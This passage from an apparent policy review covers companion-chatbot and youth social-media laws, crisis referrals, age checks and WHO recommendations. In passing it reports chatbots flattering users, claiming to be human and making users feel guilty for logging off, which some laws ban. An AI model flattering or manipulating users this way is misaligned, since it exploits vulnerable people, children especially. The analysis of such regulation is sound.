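| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Similar crisis and disclosure rules, plus break reminders and limits on sexual content for users known to be children |
| New York's second companion law | January 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" companion features for under-18s |

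#### Companion chatbots

Twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, although there is little evidence that people follow these referrals. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot should respond if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral.

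Nine of the 12 laws don't take effect until 2027, so it is too early to judge most of them by their results. Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number could rise even if nobody contacted a crisis line. Asking crisis lines to count the people who contact them after a chatbot referral would be more informative.

Most of the 12 laws protect children only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a child. That is a serious gap if companies are bad at recognizing children. Common Sense Media testers spent a week posing as young teenagers on ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over about 1,000 prompts, they mentioned middle school and even said they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched them to its teen protections.

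Newer laws are meant to close this gap. California's "Adam's Law", signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). California also passed rules that month requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, and banned addictive social media features for under-16s, according to Levy (2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

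New York's second law, signed on 28 October, lets the state attorney general sue companies whose chatbots use banned features with children. Courts could order a company to pay damages or shut the chatbot down. The banned features include simulated emotional relationships and "flattery or sycophancy", according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). The newsletter objects that the law doesn't clearly distinguish encouragement from flattery. This concern is fair, because a cautious company might stop its chatbot from praising a child's homework.

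Age checks may also require adults to prove their age to use a companion. New York requires companies to offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These rules reduce the privacy risk, but people still have to trust the company to delete the data.

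#### Social media

Australia's law puts the duty on platforms, which can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and doesn't punish children or parents. The government says platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. That is a large effect on accounts, but some children had several, and others may have opened new ones with a false age.

The law could help settle whether a teenager benefits from quitting only if their friends quit too, since it applies to whole classes at once. Researchers could compare Australians just under and just over 16, although many 16-year-olds will also have lost online contact with younger friends. Comparing Australia's trends with those in similar countries would help, but neither method is as reliable as a randomised trial.

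The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. In 2024, after the European Commission opened an investigation, TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke the Act. The first case shows that the Act can change a product, but neither case is evidence that it has improved anyone's mental health.

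#### The WHO workshop

In January 2026, more than 30 experts met at an online workshop organised by Delft University of Technology with support from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) makes three recommendations. Governments, health systems and companies should treat generative AI use as a public mental health concern, even when the products are not sold for mental health. Assessments of AI should monitor its effects on mental health, including long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Developers should design mental health tools with experts and people who have lived experience, including young people.

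The workshop's recommendations don't bind any government. The first makes sense given how many people seek emotional support from general-purpose chatbots. The second could fill the largest gap in the evidence, especially if it leads to independent studies of the safeguards companies already use.

### Who could lose out?

Restrictions could leave some people without any support. One person in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues was in distress about being LGBTQ+ and couldn't tell their family or friends. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of adult students who used a companion chatbot said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. We can't know what those students would have done without it, but their accounts are a good reason not to remove a companion without offering an alternative. Companies should also give notice before they change one, since sudden changes have left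 some users grieving.

Adults can also reasonably object to governments choosing their companions. People are free to form friendships that others think unwise. The four-week trial detected no difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots, which is too little evidence to justify banning warm companions for adults. The case for restricting deception is much stronger, because an adult who wants an affectionate companion loses very little if it can't claim to be human or make them feel guilty for logging off.
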